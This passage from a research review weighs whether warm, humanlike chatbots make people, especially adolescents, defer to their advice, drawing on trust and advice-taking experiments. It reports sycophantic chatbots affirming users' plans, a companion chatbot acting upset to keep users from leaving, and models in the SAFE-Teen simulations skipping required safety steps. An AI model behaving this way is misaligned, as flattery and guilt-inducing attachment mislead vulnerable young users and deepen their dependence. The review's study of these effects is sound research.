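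Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often (B = 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46), while those who attributed more experience (capacity for feeling) to it switched less often (B = −1.04, interval −2.04 to −0.04). B is the difference in switching rate, in percentage points, for each extra point on the 100-point rating scale. If two participants both see almost no capacity for feeling in ChatGPT but one rates its intelligence 25 points higher, or about one standard deviation, the model predicts that this participant will switch about 8 percentage points more often. The evidence for this relationship is strong, but the relationship is modest compared with the variation between individuals, whose switching rates had a standard deviation of about 37 points.

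The figures for experience and intelligence can't be compared directly, because the model allows the effect of each attribution to depend on the other. The larger figure, −1.04 for experience, probably describes people who attribute no intelligence to ChatGPT at all, whereas the average rating for intelligence was 59. An analysis of individual decisions gave coefficients of almost equal size, 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience. In that analysis, the negative link with experience was weaker among people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT. A chatbot that seems both intelligent and capable of feeling may therefore lose little of its influence.

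Attributions of consciousness were related to both kinds of mind, but more strongly to experience. Their correlation was 0.25 with general trust in ChatGPT's advice and −0.10 with taking it. The negative correlation accounts for only 1% of the variation, and the Bayesian analysis did not establish that it differs from zero. The analysis did give strong evidence against the positive correlation that the first view might lead one to expect.

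People who often used social AI such as Replika or Character.AI attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also took less of its advice. This is also some evidence against the first view, although these users may respond differently to a companion they have talked to for months than to ChatGPT in a quiz.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a machine with emotions may strike people as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. Their study can't establish this, because they measured the traits people attributed to ChatGPT but did not vary them experimentally. Perhaps some people think well of new technology, and so both rate ChatGPT as intelligent and accept its answers. Taking the quiz did not seem to alter the ratings, since ChatGPT's average intelligence rating was about the same whether people took the quiz first (60) or rated it first (58).

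The researchers also excluded 82 people who failed too many checks on whether they remembered ChatGPT's last answer. This is normal practice, but it removes inattentive participants, who may be the most prone to automation bias. It would be unfair to call the rest gullible, because anyone who believed the answers were ChatGPT's had good reason to follow them. The advice was right only about 62% of the time, but the real ChatGPT would probably do far better on such questions.

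A newer experiment provides less support for the second view. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked adults how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and a third group received no advice. The researchers told participants truthfully whether their adviser was a person or a chatbot, and would carry out any winner's decision.

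Participants saw ChatGPT as much more competent than the human advisers, but this had no detectable effect on how much they gave to charity. They rated it as much more rational (by 0.98 standard deviations) and much more trustworthy (0.92). Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

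This is an imperfect test of deference because the chatbot mostly supported what people already wanted to do. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged them outright. It suggested a sum more often than human advisers (in 64% of conversations against 33%), but the average suggestions were almost the same, at £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for people. Participants may also have felt that a rational adviser has no special knowledge of how generous they ought to be.

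The ratings suggest how sycophancy and the machine heuristic might work together. Participants found both human and chatbot advisers less manipulative the more the advisers seemed to agree with them. Someone who also assumes that machines are impartial could mistake a chatbot's flattery for an independent opinion.

### Personal questions and fluent voices

The second view is most convincing for questions with a correct answer. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment in which people preferred a human adviser for naming the emotion on a face and a machine for doing a sum. People seem to judge an adviser's competence separately for each kind of task.

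*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations when AI seemed more capable and the matter did not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for skin cancer checks because they feel their own circumstances matter.

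The preference for AI was also stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. According to MIT Sloan, coders judged how capable AI seemed in each setting. This is a weakness of the meta-analysis because participants may have judged it differently.

Logg and colleagues' participants followed an algorithm's advice on romantic attraction, but they were predicting a stranger's tastes and had nothing to lose if the date went badly. A 14-year-old deciding whether to confront a friend might care much more about whether the adviser understands them. Colombatto and colleagues accept that the capacity for emotion might matter more than intelligence in advice on relationships or mental health. On those topics, the negative link between attributing experience to an AI and taking its advice could disappear or reverse.

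These averages may also be a poor guide to teenagers who already talk to a chatbot about their distress. They have chosen it over the people they could have asked, some perhaps because they think it knows more about anxiety than their friends do.

Competence and warmth are also hard to separate in what a chatbot writes. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that follow-up questions and expressions of empathy can affect how competent a language model seems, and that users may mistake polished writing for reliability. Suppose a chatbot remembers that a teenager's exam is on Thursday and asks how the revision is going. The teenager may take the question as a sign that the chatbot cares and that it has followed the conversation. If the teenager then takes its advice, either impression could be the reason.

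In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and found that both capability and anthropomorphism influenced whether people accepted AI. Baines and colleagues also conclude that seeing human traits in an AI adviser can increase trust in it and use of its advice.

The effect of a colder voice therefore depends on what the designer removes. Deleting "I'm always here for you" removes a cue that the chatbot can feel, but doesn't change the quality of the explanation. If perceived competence drives deference, the teenager should follow the advice as readily as before, or perhaps more readily if the reply now reads like a textbook. Also removing the follow-up questions could make the chatbot seem less intelligent, and on this view the teenager should then defer less. Experiments that randomly vary humanlike cues would settle this better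 than correlations between attributions and advice-taking.

Emotional needs may also affect how competent a machine seems. In the Chinese study *谁更听信AI?* ("Who is more inclined to believe AI?"), Shu, Jia and He warn that people with high attachment anxiety, a persistent fear of rejection or abandonment by those close to them, may favour algorithms irrationally and adopt wrong suggestions. If such people follow a machine because they find it easier to trust than other people, their deference has a social cause, even if they would say they follow it because it knows best.

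None of the experiments described here tested adolescents. The closest evidence at that age is the interview mentioned earlier with a Chinese middle-school student who would believe a chatbot over their own answer. One interview cannot show how common this is, but there is reason to expect it at school, where pupils mostly ask about subjects they have not yet mastered. The chatbot's answer will therefore usually look better than their own and be better, which gives them little practice in noticing when it is wrong.

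## The case for keeping warmth in chatbots for young people

The third view starts from adolescents who ask nobody for help. Some are ashamed, some expect a parent to panic, and others have no adult they trust. They may tell a warm, nonjudgmental chatbot things they tell nobody else, and good advice can't help someone who never asks for it or closes the app. People who hold this view accept that chatbots sometimes give bad advice. They would improve the advice, make the chatbot honest about its limits and have it send users to people who can help. They argue that making the chatbot colder would drive away the users who most need help without improving its advice.

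In the invented example used earlier, the teenager followed 56 good and 8 bad pieces of advice from the plain chatbot, and 68 good and 12 bad from humanlike version A, which put the break-even ratio of harm to benefit at 3. Now suppose that a quarter of users leave the plain chatbot because of its manner and get no advice anywhere else. Its averages fall to 42 good and 6 bad pieces, and the break-even ratio rises to about 4.3. The ratio can never rise above about 5.7 (68 divided by 12), however many users the plain chatbot loses, because beyond that point version A does more harm than having no chatbot at all. The risk of losing users is therefore a good reason for warmth in a chatbot that gives revision tips, but a much weaker one when the advice concerns doses of medicine.

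### What young people tell chatbots

Many young people take private problems to chatbots. In a Youth Endowment Fund survey of 11,000 children aged 13 to 16 in England and Wales, a quarter had turned to one for mental health support, more than had used mental health websites or telephone helplines. Among victims of serious violence, 38% had done so, according to The Independent's *One in four teens turning to AI chatbots for mental health support*. Thorn's *youth perspectives survey 2025* found that 29% of minors had taken sensitive or personal topics to a chatbot, including romantic feelings (21%) and sexual health (18%).

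Fear of other people's reactions probably explains some of this. *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) reports a survey of 362 young people, some of them over 18. Only about 12% said they would feel inadequate if they sought therapy, but about 40% worried about what others would think. About 27% had talked to a chatbot about their feelings or problems, and 79% of those found it helpful.

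Most of the young Americans in one survey who sought a chatbot's advice when distressed had told nobody that they did so. This is limited evidence that they kept the problem itself secret, since they may still have told a friend about it. The survey's researchers, quoted in Psychiatric News' *one in five adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice*, suggest that chatbots may help young people avoid the stigma of confiding in someone. They add that this privacy is risky if no trusted adult or health professional knows about the conversations.

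*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, quotes a user who could speak freely "because there was no real person in the conversation who could judge me". This supports the claim that chatbots lead people to share secrets, but it complicates the case for humanlike cues. The user valued the absence of a person, and a chatbot that seems more like a person might be harder to confide in.

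### ChatGPT's advice with and without a label

In *AI Aversion?*, Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2026) tested how young people judge mental health advice when they know a machine wrote it. They took 36 questions from ung.no, a Norwegian government service where health professionals answer young people's anonymous questions, and put the same questions to GPT-4. Each of 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 then read two questions, each with one answer from a professional and one from ChatGPT. About half saw labels naming the source, and the rest were told only that the answers came from an online help service.

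Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on four statements, and average ratings were above 5 for both sources throughout. The table shows the average gap between the ratings for ChatGPT and for the professionals, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across participants, as calculated from the published test statistics. A positive number means ChatGPT scored higher.

| Measure | Without labels | With labels |
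|---|---|---|
| Makes the person asking feel seen and heard | 0.14 | −0.19 |
| Relevant | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Useful | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Recommended ChatGPT's answers | 39% | 24% |
| Recommended both | 34% | 31% |
| Recommended the professionals' answers | 27% | 46% |

Without labels, ChatGPT had a small but statistically significant lead over the professionals on all four ratings. With labels, the only significant difference was that the professionals were rated better at making the person feel seen and heard. The label significantly lowered only that rating of ChatGPT's answers.

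Participants' written comments suggest that ChatGPT's lead did not come from a warm tone. When the answers were unlabelled, 34% of participants praised ChatGPT's concrete, practical advice and 5% praised the professionals'. For compassion, the figures were 12% and 30%. Labelling ChatGPT's answers also seems to have made them sound colder, since complaints that they were too factual and cold rose from 8% to 16%. Part of that rise may be due to phrases such as "As an AI, I cannot provide a diagnosis", which the researchers removed from the unlabelled answers but may have left in the labelled ones.

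For supporters of warmth, the experiment suggests that honesty about AI authorship has a drawback. Knowing that a machine wrote the advice made young people less likely to recommend it, even though they found it about as useful as a professional's. Brandtzaeg and colleagues worry that this aversion could keep young people from useful help, but accept that it may also protect them where mistakes are serious. They favour services that combine AI with human professionals.

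However, the experiment did not vary warmth, so it cannot show whether a warmer tone would make up for the label. Participants judged answers to someone else's question and received no advice to follow themselves. Most were probably adults. The researchers also left out questions about suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse, where rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice would matter most.

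### A prototype chatbot for online safety

Help-seeking is closer to behaviour than a recommendation is. In *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot*, Charles, Sauer and colleagues (2026) asked 224 Australian school students (average age 16.8) to try a prototype chatbot that directs young people to support services. The students played characters with problems such as cyberbullying. Each student used two versions, one that let them type freely and one that offered menus. Both linked to real services.

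With each version, 63% of students said their character had clicked a support link. That is encouraging, since only 39% of the group thought they were likely to seek help outside family and friends when worried. But the students were choosing for an invented character, and a real victim of blackmail over intimate images has more to fear from asking for help.

Students who clicked a link in the conversational version trusted that version more than those who did not (3.68 against 3.14 out of 5), and the gap for the menu version was about the same. They rated their trust after deciding whether to click, so a useful link may have raised their trust, rather than trust leading them to click. Overall trust in the two versions was nearly equal, at 3.48 for the conversational version and 3.56 for the menu version.

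This is only weak evidence against warmth, because the conversational version was not very warm. It chose prewritten replies based on what students typed, and it sometimes failed to interpret their messages. Some students wanted it to show more care and emotion, and Charles and colleagues recommend testing warmer, more reassuring language.

The students were split on whether the chatbot should have humanlike cues such as a name or a face, with 39% saying yes, 34% saying no and 27% unsure. One student thought a face would make problems harder to talk about and wanted something "similar to a confessional booth". A larger share, 69%, thought the service should guarantee anonymity.

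### Three kinds of warmth

"Warmth" covers at least three things a chatbot can do, and the case for keeping one of them may not extend to the others.

- **Acknowledging a feeling** means recognising what the user has said, as in "Being left out like that hurts, and it makes sense that you're upset."
- **Claiming to have feelings** means describing an inner life, as in "I felt so sad when I read that."
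- **Promising a relationship** means offering lasting commitment, as in "I'll always be here for you."

A chatbot can acknowledge a user's feelings without pretending to be more than software. A chatbot that says it feels sad encourages the user to believe it has experiences, and if it promises to always be there, the company may break that promise by changing or closing the service.

Most of the benefits described so far seem to need only acknowledgement. A young person can feel seen and heard when a reply shows that the chatbot has understood the problem, and privacy doesn't depend on the chatbot having a personality. Claiming to have feelings may even discourage disclosure by teenagers who confide in a chatbot because it has no feelings to hurt. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* also describes a companion character that acted upset when its user planned to be away,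 and reports that some users felt guilty about leaving a chatbot or pursuing relationships offline.

The best experimental evidence on this point comes from adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that claimed emotions and lived experience, talked about itself and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which they talked to briefly every weekday for four weeks.

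On a scale from 0 to 100, participants were only 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information with relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot than with relationship-avoiding ones. The average across all versions was already 68. Participants felt 10.3 points better understood by the relationship-seeking versions, although that feeling faded over the month. They did not find those versions reliably more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points), but they were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended.

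This suggests that a chatbot's claims of feelings and its promises do little to increase disclosure and more to increase attachment. The central fear about cold chatbots is that a distressed 14-year-old who gets a stiff first reply will leave. The study did not test this, because its participants had agreed to talk to their chatbots every weekday. Adolescents may also care more about tone than these adults did, as Kim and colleagues' finding that their participants preferred a relational style suggests.

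### Whether warmth does young people good

Critics of warm chatbots object that liking a chatbot or confiding in it is not a benefit in itself. A teenager may tell a chatbot about a problem, feel better for an hour and be no closer to solving it. The young people most drawn to warmth may also be those most at risk from depending on it. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in which the heaviest users included those who had been bullied or had experienced violence at home, and many were unhappy with the outcome.

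Trials that measure outcomes give mixed results. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials of chatbots designed to improve mental health or health behaviour. It focused on adolescents and young adults, defined as ages 15 to 39. Chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations compared with control groups, a small to moderate effect. But the benefit was not significant in trials where the control group received an active alternative, such as usual treatment. Most of the chatbots followed fixed rules and used established methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy, so the average is weak evidence about ChatGPT and even weaker evidence about warmth. However, users in six trials valued a chatbot's empathy or the sense of being heard.

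Results for loneliness also conflict. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), by contrast, loneliness fell faster among college students who had the wellbeing app Flourish than among those without it. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of the relationship-seeking style on emotional or social health after four weeks.

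There is much less evidence about under-18s. Nicol, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*, examined feasibility and acceptability, which concern whether adolescents can and will use such a program more than whether it works. Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, described a planned randomised trial of Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose supporting evidence then came from adults. Even a clear success in such a trial would not show that warmth was responsible unless the comparison group used the same program without the warmth.

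Supporters of warmth can reply that a chatbot should be compared with what the teenager would otherwise have, which may be nothing. A trial whose comparison group texts a friendly student is weak evidence about someone who has nobody to text. Supporters can also argue that dependence comes mainly from promises of a relationship, and that designers can remove these while still letting the chatbot acknowledge feelings.

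Simulations suggest that designers can at least reduce the problem of emotional dependence. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model play teenagers aged 13 to 17 in conversations with 18 chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians. Another model judged the replies. The researchers ran the conversations with and without an instruction that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to explain that it was not human, avoid emotional dependence and encourage support from trusted people. The instruction cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. However, replies that fully met the standard rose only from about 4% to 18%, while those that partly met it rose from 42% to 67%.

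Referring teenagers to other people is the hardest part of the remedy, because some use a chatbot precisely to avoid people. When the simulated teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the instruction and by 1.6 with it. Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply. When that reasoning identified a risk but the model skipped or delayed a required step, the stated reason was almost always that the teenager had refused. Respecting a refusal can keep a teenager talking, but it can also mean that nobody else learns of the danger. Combining better advice with warmth may also be difficult, since training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate.

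A trial could test the disagreement by giving under-18s the same advice in four voices: a plain one, one that acknowledges their feelings, one that also claims to have feelings itself, and one that also promises a relationship. Months later, researchers would have to find out whether the adolescents, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, had acted on the advice, talked to another person about the problem and felt better. If acknowledgement alone kept as many users and helped them as much, there would be little reason to keep the claims and promises. If isolated adolescents stayed only for the promises and were better off, the critics would have to reconsider. If they stayed but withdrew from other people, the result would support the objection about dependence.

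## Whether humanlike design changes what adults do

The three views first differ on what people do after a chatbot advises them. If humanlike cues create deference, people should act on a humanlike chatbot's advice more often than on the same advice from a plain one. If deference depends on perceived competence, the cues might leave behaviour much the same, whether or not they raise ratings of trust. Either result is compatible with the argument for warmth, which depends more on whether people keep talking to the chatbot. Experiments with adults partly test these predictions. On the whole, their results fit the second view better than the first, but very few of the experiments both varied humanlike cues and measured whether people took the advice.

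### Humanlikeness and rated trust

Two older meta-analyses found that people trust machines more when the machines seem human. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) summarises one that covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants. It found a medium-sized positive effect on trust, which by convention means roughly half a standard deviation. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 108 samples with 11,053 people, included chatbots and other software as well as physical robots, and also found a positive link with trust.

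Neither result shows that people obey humanlike machines. Blut and colleagues measured how humanlike customers thought a robot was, not how humanlike its design was. A customer who enjoys dealing with a robot may rate it as both more humanlike and more trustworthy, so the link between those ratings can't show what adding a humanlike cue would do. The study's main outcome was whether customers intended to use the robot, and someone willing to have a robot greet them in a restaurant might still not want its advice on medication.

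Blut and colleagues also examined why people might be more willing to use a robot that seems humanlike. They found more support for explanations based on how intelligent and useful the robot seemed than for those based on rapport. This finding is closer to the second view, since it suggests that a humanlike machine gains influence partly by seeming capable.

Later experiments are less consistent. Haresamudram and colleagues showed people videos of an agent that was either a humanoid robot or a plain speaker, with one of four voices that varied in how human they sounded. Both the body and the voice affected how humanlike the agent seemed, but neither significantly affected trust.

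Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies of trust published between January 2023 and June 2025. Only seven measured behaviour, and 24 relied entirely on what participants reported. Five dealt with humanlike qualities, with mixed results. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect how people behaved towards it. Another, which measured only behaviour, found no difference between humanlike explanations and other kinds. In a third, presenting an adviser as more or less human affected whether people accepted its advice, but only when the researchers held its perceived competence constant. That can happen when a humanlike description has two opposite effects, such as making an adviser seem more appealing but less expert.

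The other two studies found that humanlikeness did matter, with qualifications. In a survey of existing users, those who saw their voice assistant as more humanlike had more faith in its integrity, but the researchers did not vary the assistant's design. In an experiment with chatbots, warmth produced more trust than competence when the chatbot was humanlike, and the reverse was true when it was machine-like. The same friendly sentence might therefore increase trust more when a chatbot has a name and a face than when it has a robot icon. The five studies averaged only 197 participants, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

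### Live chats in six countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran a much larger test. In their first study, which examined what makes a chatbot seem human, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and then rated it. About 68% called it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when participants described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many more mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) or how fast it replied (23%). People who rate a chatbot as conscious may therefore not believe it very firmly, and may not have thought about it before being asked.

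The second study tested the effects of design. It had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, all of whom knew that they were talking to a language model. The researchers varied two sets of cues independently, which gave four versions of the chatbot:

- **Appearance and manner.** The humanlike setting had a human emoji and a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), used slang and emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like setting had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral replies of consistent length.
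- **Sociability.** The sociable setting showed empathy and warmth, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other setting kept to facts and the task.

On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, participants rated the version with both sets of humanlike cues 0.386 points higher than the version with neither (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Appearance cues alone raised the rating by 0.204 points and sociability cues alone by 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. The cues had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

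People also sent more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation), which gives some support to the third view. However, the conversations lasted only four or five minutes, and the humanlike chatbot wrote more itself, which may have encouraged users to do the same. Message counts also don't measure what people do later, and records of conversations leave those decisions largely unobserved (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

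Across the whole sample, there was no significant rise in reported trust or in trusting behaviour, which the researchers measured with a game played for money.

### Money entrusted to a chatbot

In the trust game, each participant received 100 points, which they could later exchange for money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent. The chatbot then decided how much to give back. If x is the number of points sent and y the number returned, the participant ended with:

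payoff = (100 − x) + y

Suppose a participant sends 50 points and keeps 50. The chatbot receives 150. If it returns 75, the participant finishes with 125 points; if it returns nothing, they finish with 50. Participants gain by sending points only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives, so the number they send measures how far they trust it to do so.

Participants entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions (d = 0.002). Because a small study can miss a real difference, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out any effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. With about 600 people per version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.12.

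The trust game does not measure advice-taking, though. The chatbot recommends nothing, and participants have no answer to revise. They only have to guess whether it will share. Warmth might matter more in this game than in a quiz, since a friendly partner seems more likely to share. But the researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, and a purely selfish partner would return nothing. That warning may have outweighed any impression of kindness left by four minutes of small talk. A teenager who asks a chatbot about a quarrel gets no such warning and may well assume it is on their side.

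Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the chatbot seemed no more competent and no closer to users' goals. This fits the second view, but they did not vary competence, so the experiment can't show that users would have given more money to a chatbot that seemed more competent.

The cues were also fairly mild. GPT-4o is sociable by default, so even the plainest version may have seemed rather human. In the first study, guardrails against deception stopped the chatbot from claiming to have a body or emotions. If the second study had the same limits, it tested empathy and friendly interest but not claims of feeling or promises of a lasting relationship. The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food, and the researchers caution that people seeking medical advice or help in a crisis might respond differently.

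The results varied between countries. In Brazil, humanlike cues increased engagement, reported trust, the wish to use the chatbot again and the tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a humanlike appearance but little sociability reduced reported trust, the wish to use the chatbot again and the sense that it could be a friend.

These country results, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call exploratory, are too uncertain to support the paper's broader conclusion that the effects depend on culture. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect effects of about 0.4 standard deviations but not much smaller ones. There are 108 possible comparisons between the plainest version and the other three, across six outcomes and six countries, and about five would be significant by chance alone. The Brazilian finding about trust comes from ratings, not from the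 game. In Japan, the full set of humanlike cues did not significantly raise perceived humanlikeness, so participants there may have been reacting to something else, such as slower replies or slang.

### What people do with personal advice

Two other studies gave adults advice about their own decisions. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, while 59.5% of the control group said they had followed its suggestions.

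The study shows that people readily act on a chatbot's advice, or at least say they have. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot's instructions emphasised safety, how actionable its advice was and whether it had personal information about the user. They did not vary humanlike cues, so the study cannot show whether such cues led people to follow the advice. Only personal information reliably made a difference, raising the share who followed advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues think this was probably because the advice suited the person better, though a chatbot that knows someone's circumstances may also seem more caring.

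The 75.6% also does not measure deference, because someone who had already decided to see a doctor would count as following advice to see one. Other participants may have misremembered what they did or wanted to please the researchers. The figure does not measure overreliance either, because a filter removed potentially harmful replies, only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, before participants saw them.

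Some of the correlations are still worrying. People reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, about as often as low-stakes advice. In an exploratory analysis, they followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them, although sycophancy as a whole was not related to advice-following. People who had discussed a personal matter were no better off at the follow-up than those who had talked about hobbies. That is a problem for the third view, which depends on the advice helping people once a friendly chatbot has persuaded them to ask for it.

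The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues used a better measure of behaviour, because participants were deciding about money they could really win. They rated ChatGPT far more trustworthy than human advisers (d = 0.92) and its advice much more convincing (d = 0.91), but did not give significantly different amounts. This was still the case after the researchers accounted for the preference that participants with an adviser had stated before the conversation. That preference explained about two-thirds of the variation in what people finally gave.

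This is strong evidence against using trust ratings to predict behaviour. However, the experiment had only 572 participants, including the human advisers, and could have missed a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of talking to ChatGPT on the average donation, compared with no advice, runs from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1.

ChatGPT also gave participants little independent advice to defer to. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested giving far less, apparently because it adapted to what each person wanted. A test of deference needs an adviser who disagrees or proposes something the person would not otherwise do. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of that kind, in which advice that promoted dishonesty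 made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or a machine.

The study also compared a machine with a person, not a humanlike chatbot with a plain one. Only 64% of participants with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, though the donation result was the same when the researchers looked only at those who did. Still, a difference of almost a full standard deviation in trust had no visible effect on donations, so the much smaller differences that humanlike cues usually produce may not have one either.

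### Two experiments in Germany

Humanlike cues might also have opposite effects that cancel each other out. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two experiments with German adults. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had given patients better answers than doctors had. Some versions described the chatbot in humanlike terms (such as empathy and warmth), some in machine-like terms (such as precision and objectivity), and some in neither. Each version also stressed either the risks of AI or the progress it could bring.

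The table shows how much each description changed trust in AI on a seven-point scale, compared with an article that used neither. The figures in the last column are sums of the published coefficients.

| Description of the chatbot | Article stressing risk | Article stressing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Humanlike | +0.28 | −0.12 |

Machine-like wording raised trust, as the machine heuristic predicts, but only when the article stressed risk. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that this wording may have reassured readers. The smaller gain from humanlike wording was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

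In the second experiment, 868 people used a chatbot to learn about brain-computer interfaces. Some used Kai, which had a human picture and a warm style, and others used InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and a concise, factual style. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai (by 0.54 points out of seven), but they did not trust it more. The estimated difference in trust was −0.15 points, with a confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.07.

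Kai gave people a stronger sense of dealing with a social being, and those with a stronger sense of this trusted the chatbot more. In a further analysis, Silva Luna and colleagues estimate that this effect added 0.26 points to trust in Kai. Since people did not trust Kai more overall, something else about it must have lowered their trust by at least as much. Perhaps the warm style made it seem less expert, or the human picture seemed fake. If so, a designer who kept the sense of a social being but removed whatever put people off might create a chatbot that people trusted more.

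That explanation is less certain than the overall result. The researchers randomly assigned people to Kai or InfoBot, but they could not randomly assign how strongly people felt they were dealing with a social being. People who already trusted a chatbot may have been more likely to feel that way about it. Both experiments also measured only ratings, and neither gave participants advice to follow or reject.

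### Experiments that recorded answers

A few experiments come closer to measuring advice-taking. In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a robot advised people as they identified threats in a simulation and decided whether to kill. The robot influenced them equally whether it was physically present or virtual, and it had more influence on people who thought it was intelligent. This fits the second view, but both forms of the robot talked and showed emotion in a very humanlike way, which the researchers suggest may have masked any effect of having a body.

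In line with the first view, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people searching for information agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral, even though they could check the facts. In another experiment, with 604 adults, Chen and colleagues found that a video presenting language models as machines made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. The video changed how people thought about the models, not how the models talked, but the result suggests that a less humanlike impression can make people more careful.

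These two results concern faulty answers, which most of the other studies did not test. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful advice, participants in Maier and colleagues' study made a choice with no correct answer, and the trust game involved no advice. If warmth mainly makes people worse at rejecting bad advice, those studies would not have detected the effect.

### From adults to adolescents

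Adolescents in the American experiment by Kim and colleagues trusted the relational chatbot somewhat more, but the results from adults are a good reason not to assume that these adolescents would also have followed its advice more often.

The adult results are not good evidence that adolescents would have ignored the difference. The earlier rough estimate, which used a correlation from Colombatto and colleagues, was that the relational style might raise adolescents' advice-taking by 0.16 standard deviations. But that style raised adolescents' ratings of humanlikeness almost twice as much as the cues in the six-country experiment raised adults' ratings. Scaled down to match, the expected effect is about 0.09 standard deviations, and the trust game did not rule out an effect that small. The game does make a large effect unlikely, at least for mild cues and short chats.

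Differences between younger and older adults also give little support to the first view. In the UK study by Luettgau and colleagues, younger participants were more likely than older ones to say they had followed the chatbot's advice. But in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, ratings of humanlikeness rose with age until about 48 and then fell. In their model, an 18-year-old would rate the same chatbot about half a point lower than a 48-year-old. If young adults follow chatbots more but see them as less human, something other than anthropomorphism probably explains why they follow the advice. Familiarity is one possible explanation, because people with more experience of chatbots also followed the advice more often. However, the two studies used different people and tasks, and extending either pattern to 13-year-olds would be guesswork.

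Almost all this research leaves adolescents out. Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 28 reported participants aged 18 or over, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues name children and lonely people among the groups to study next. Participants in these experiments also talked to a chatbot that the researchers had chosen, usually once and for a few minutes, whereas a teenager who confides in a chatbot has chosen it and may return every night.

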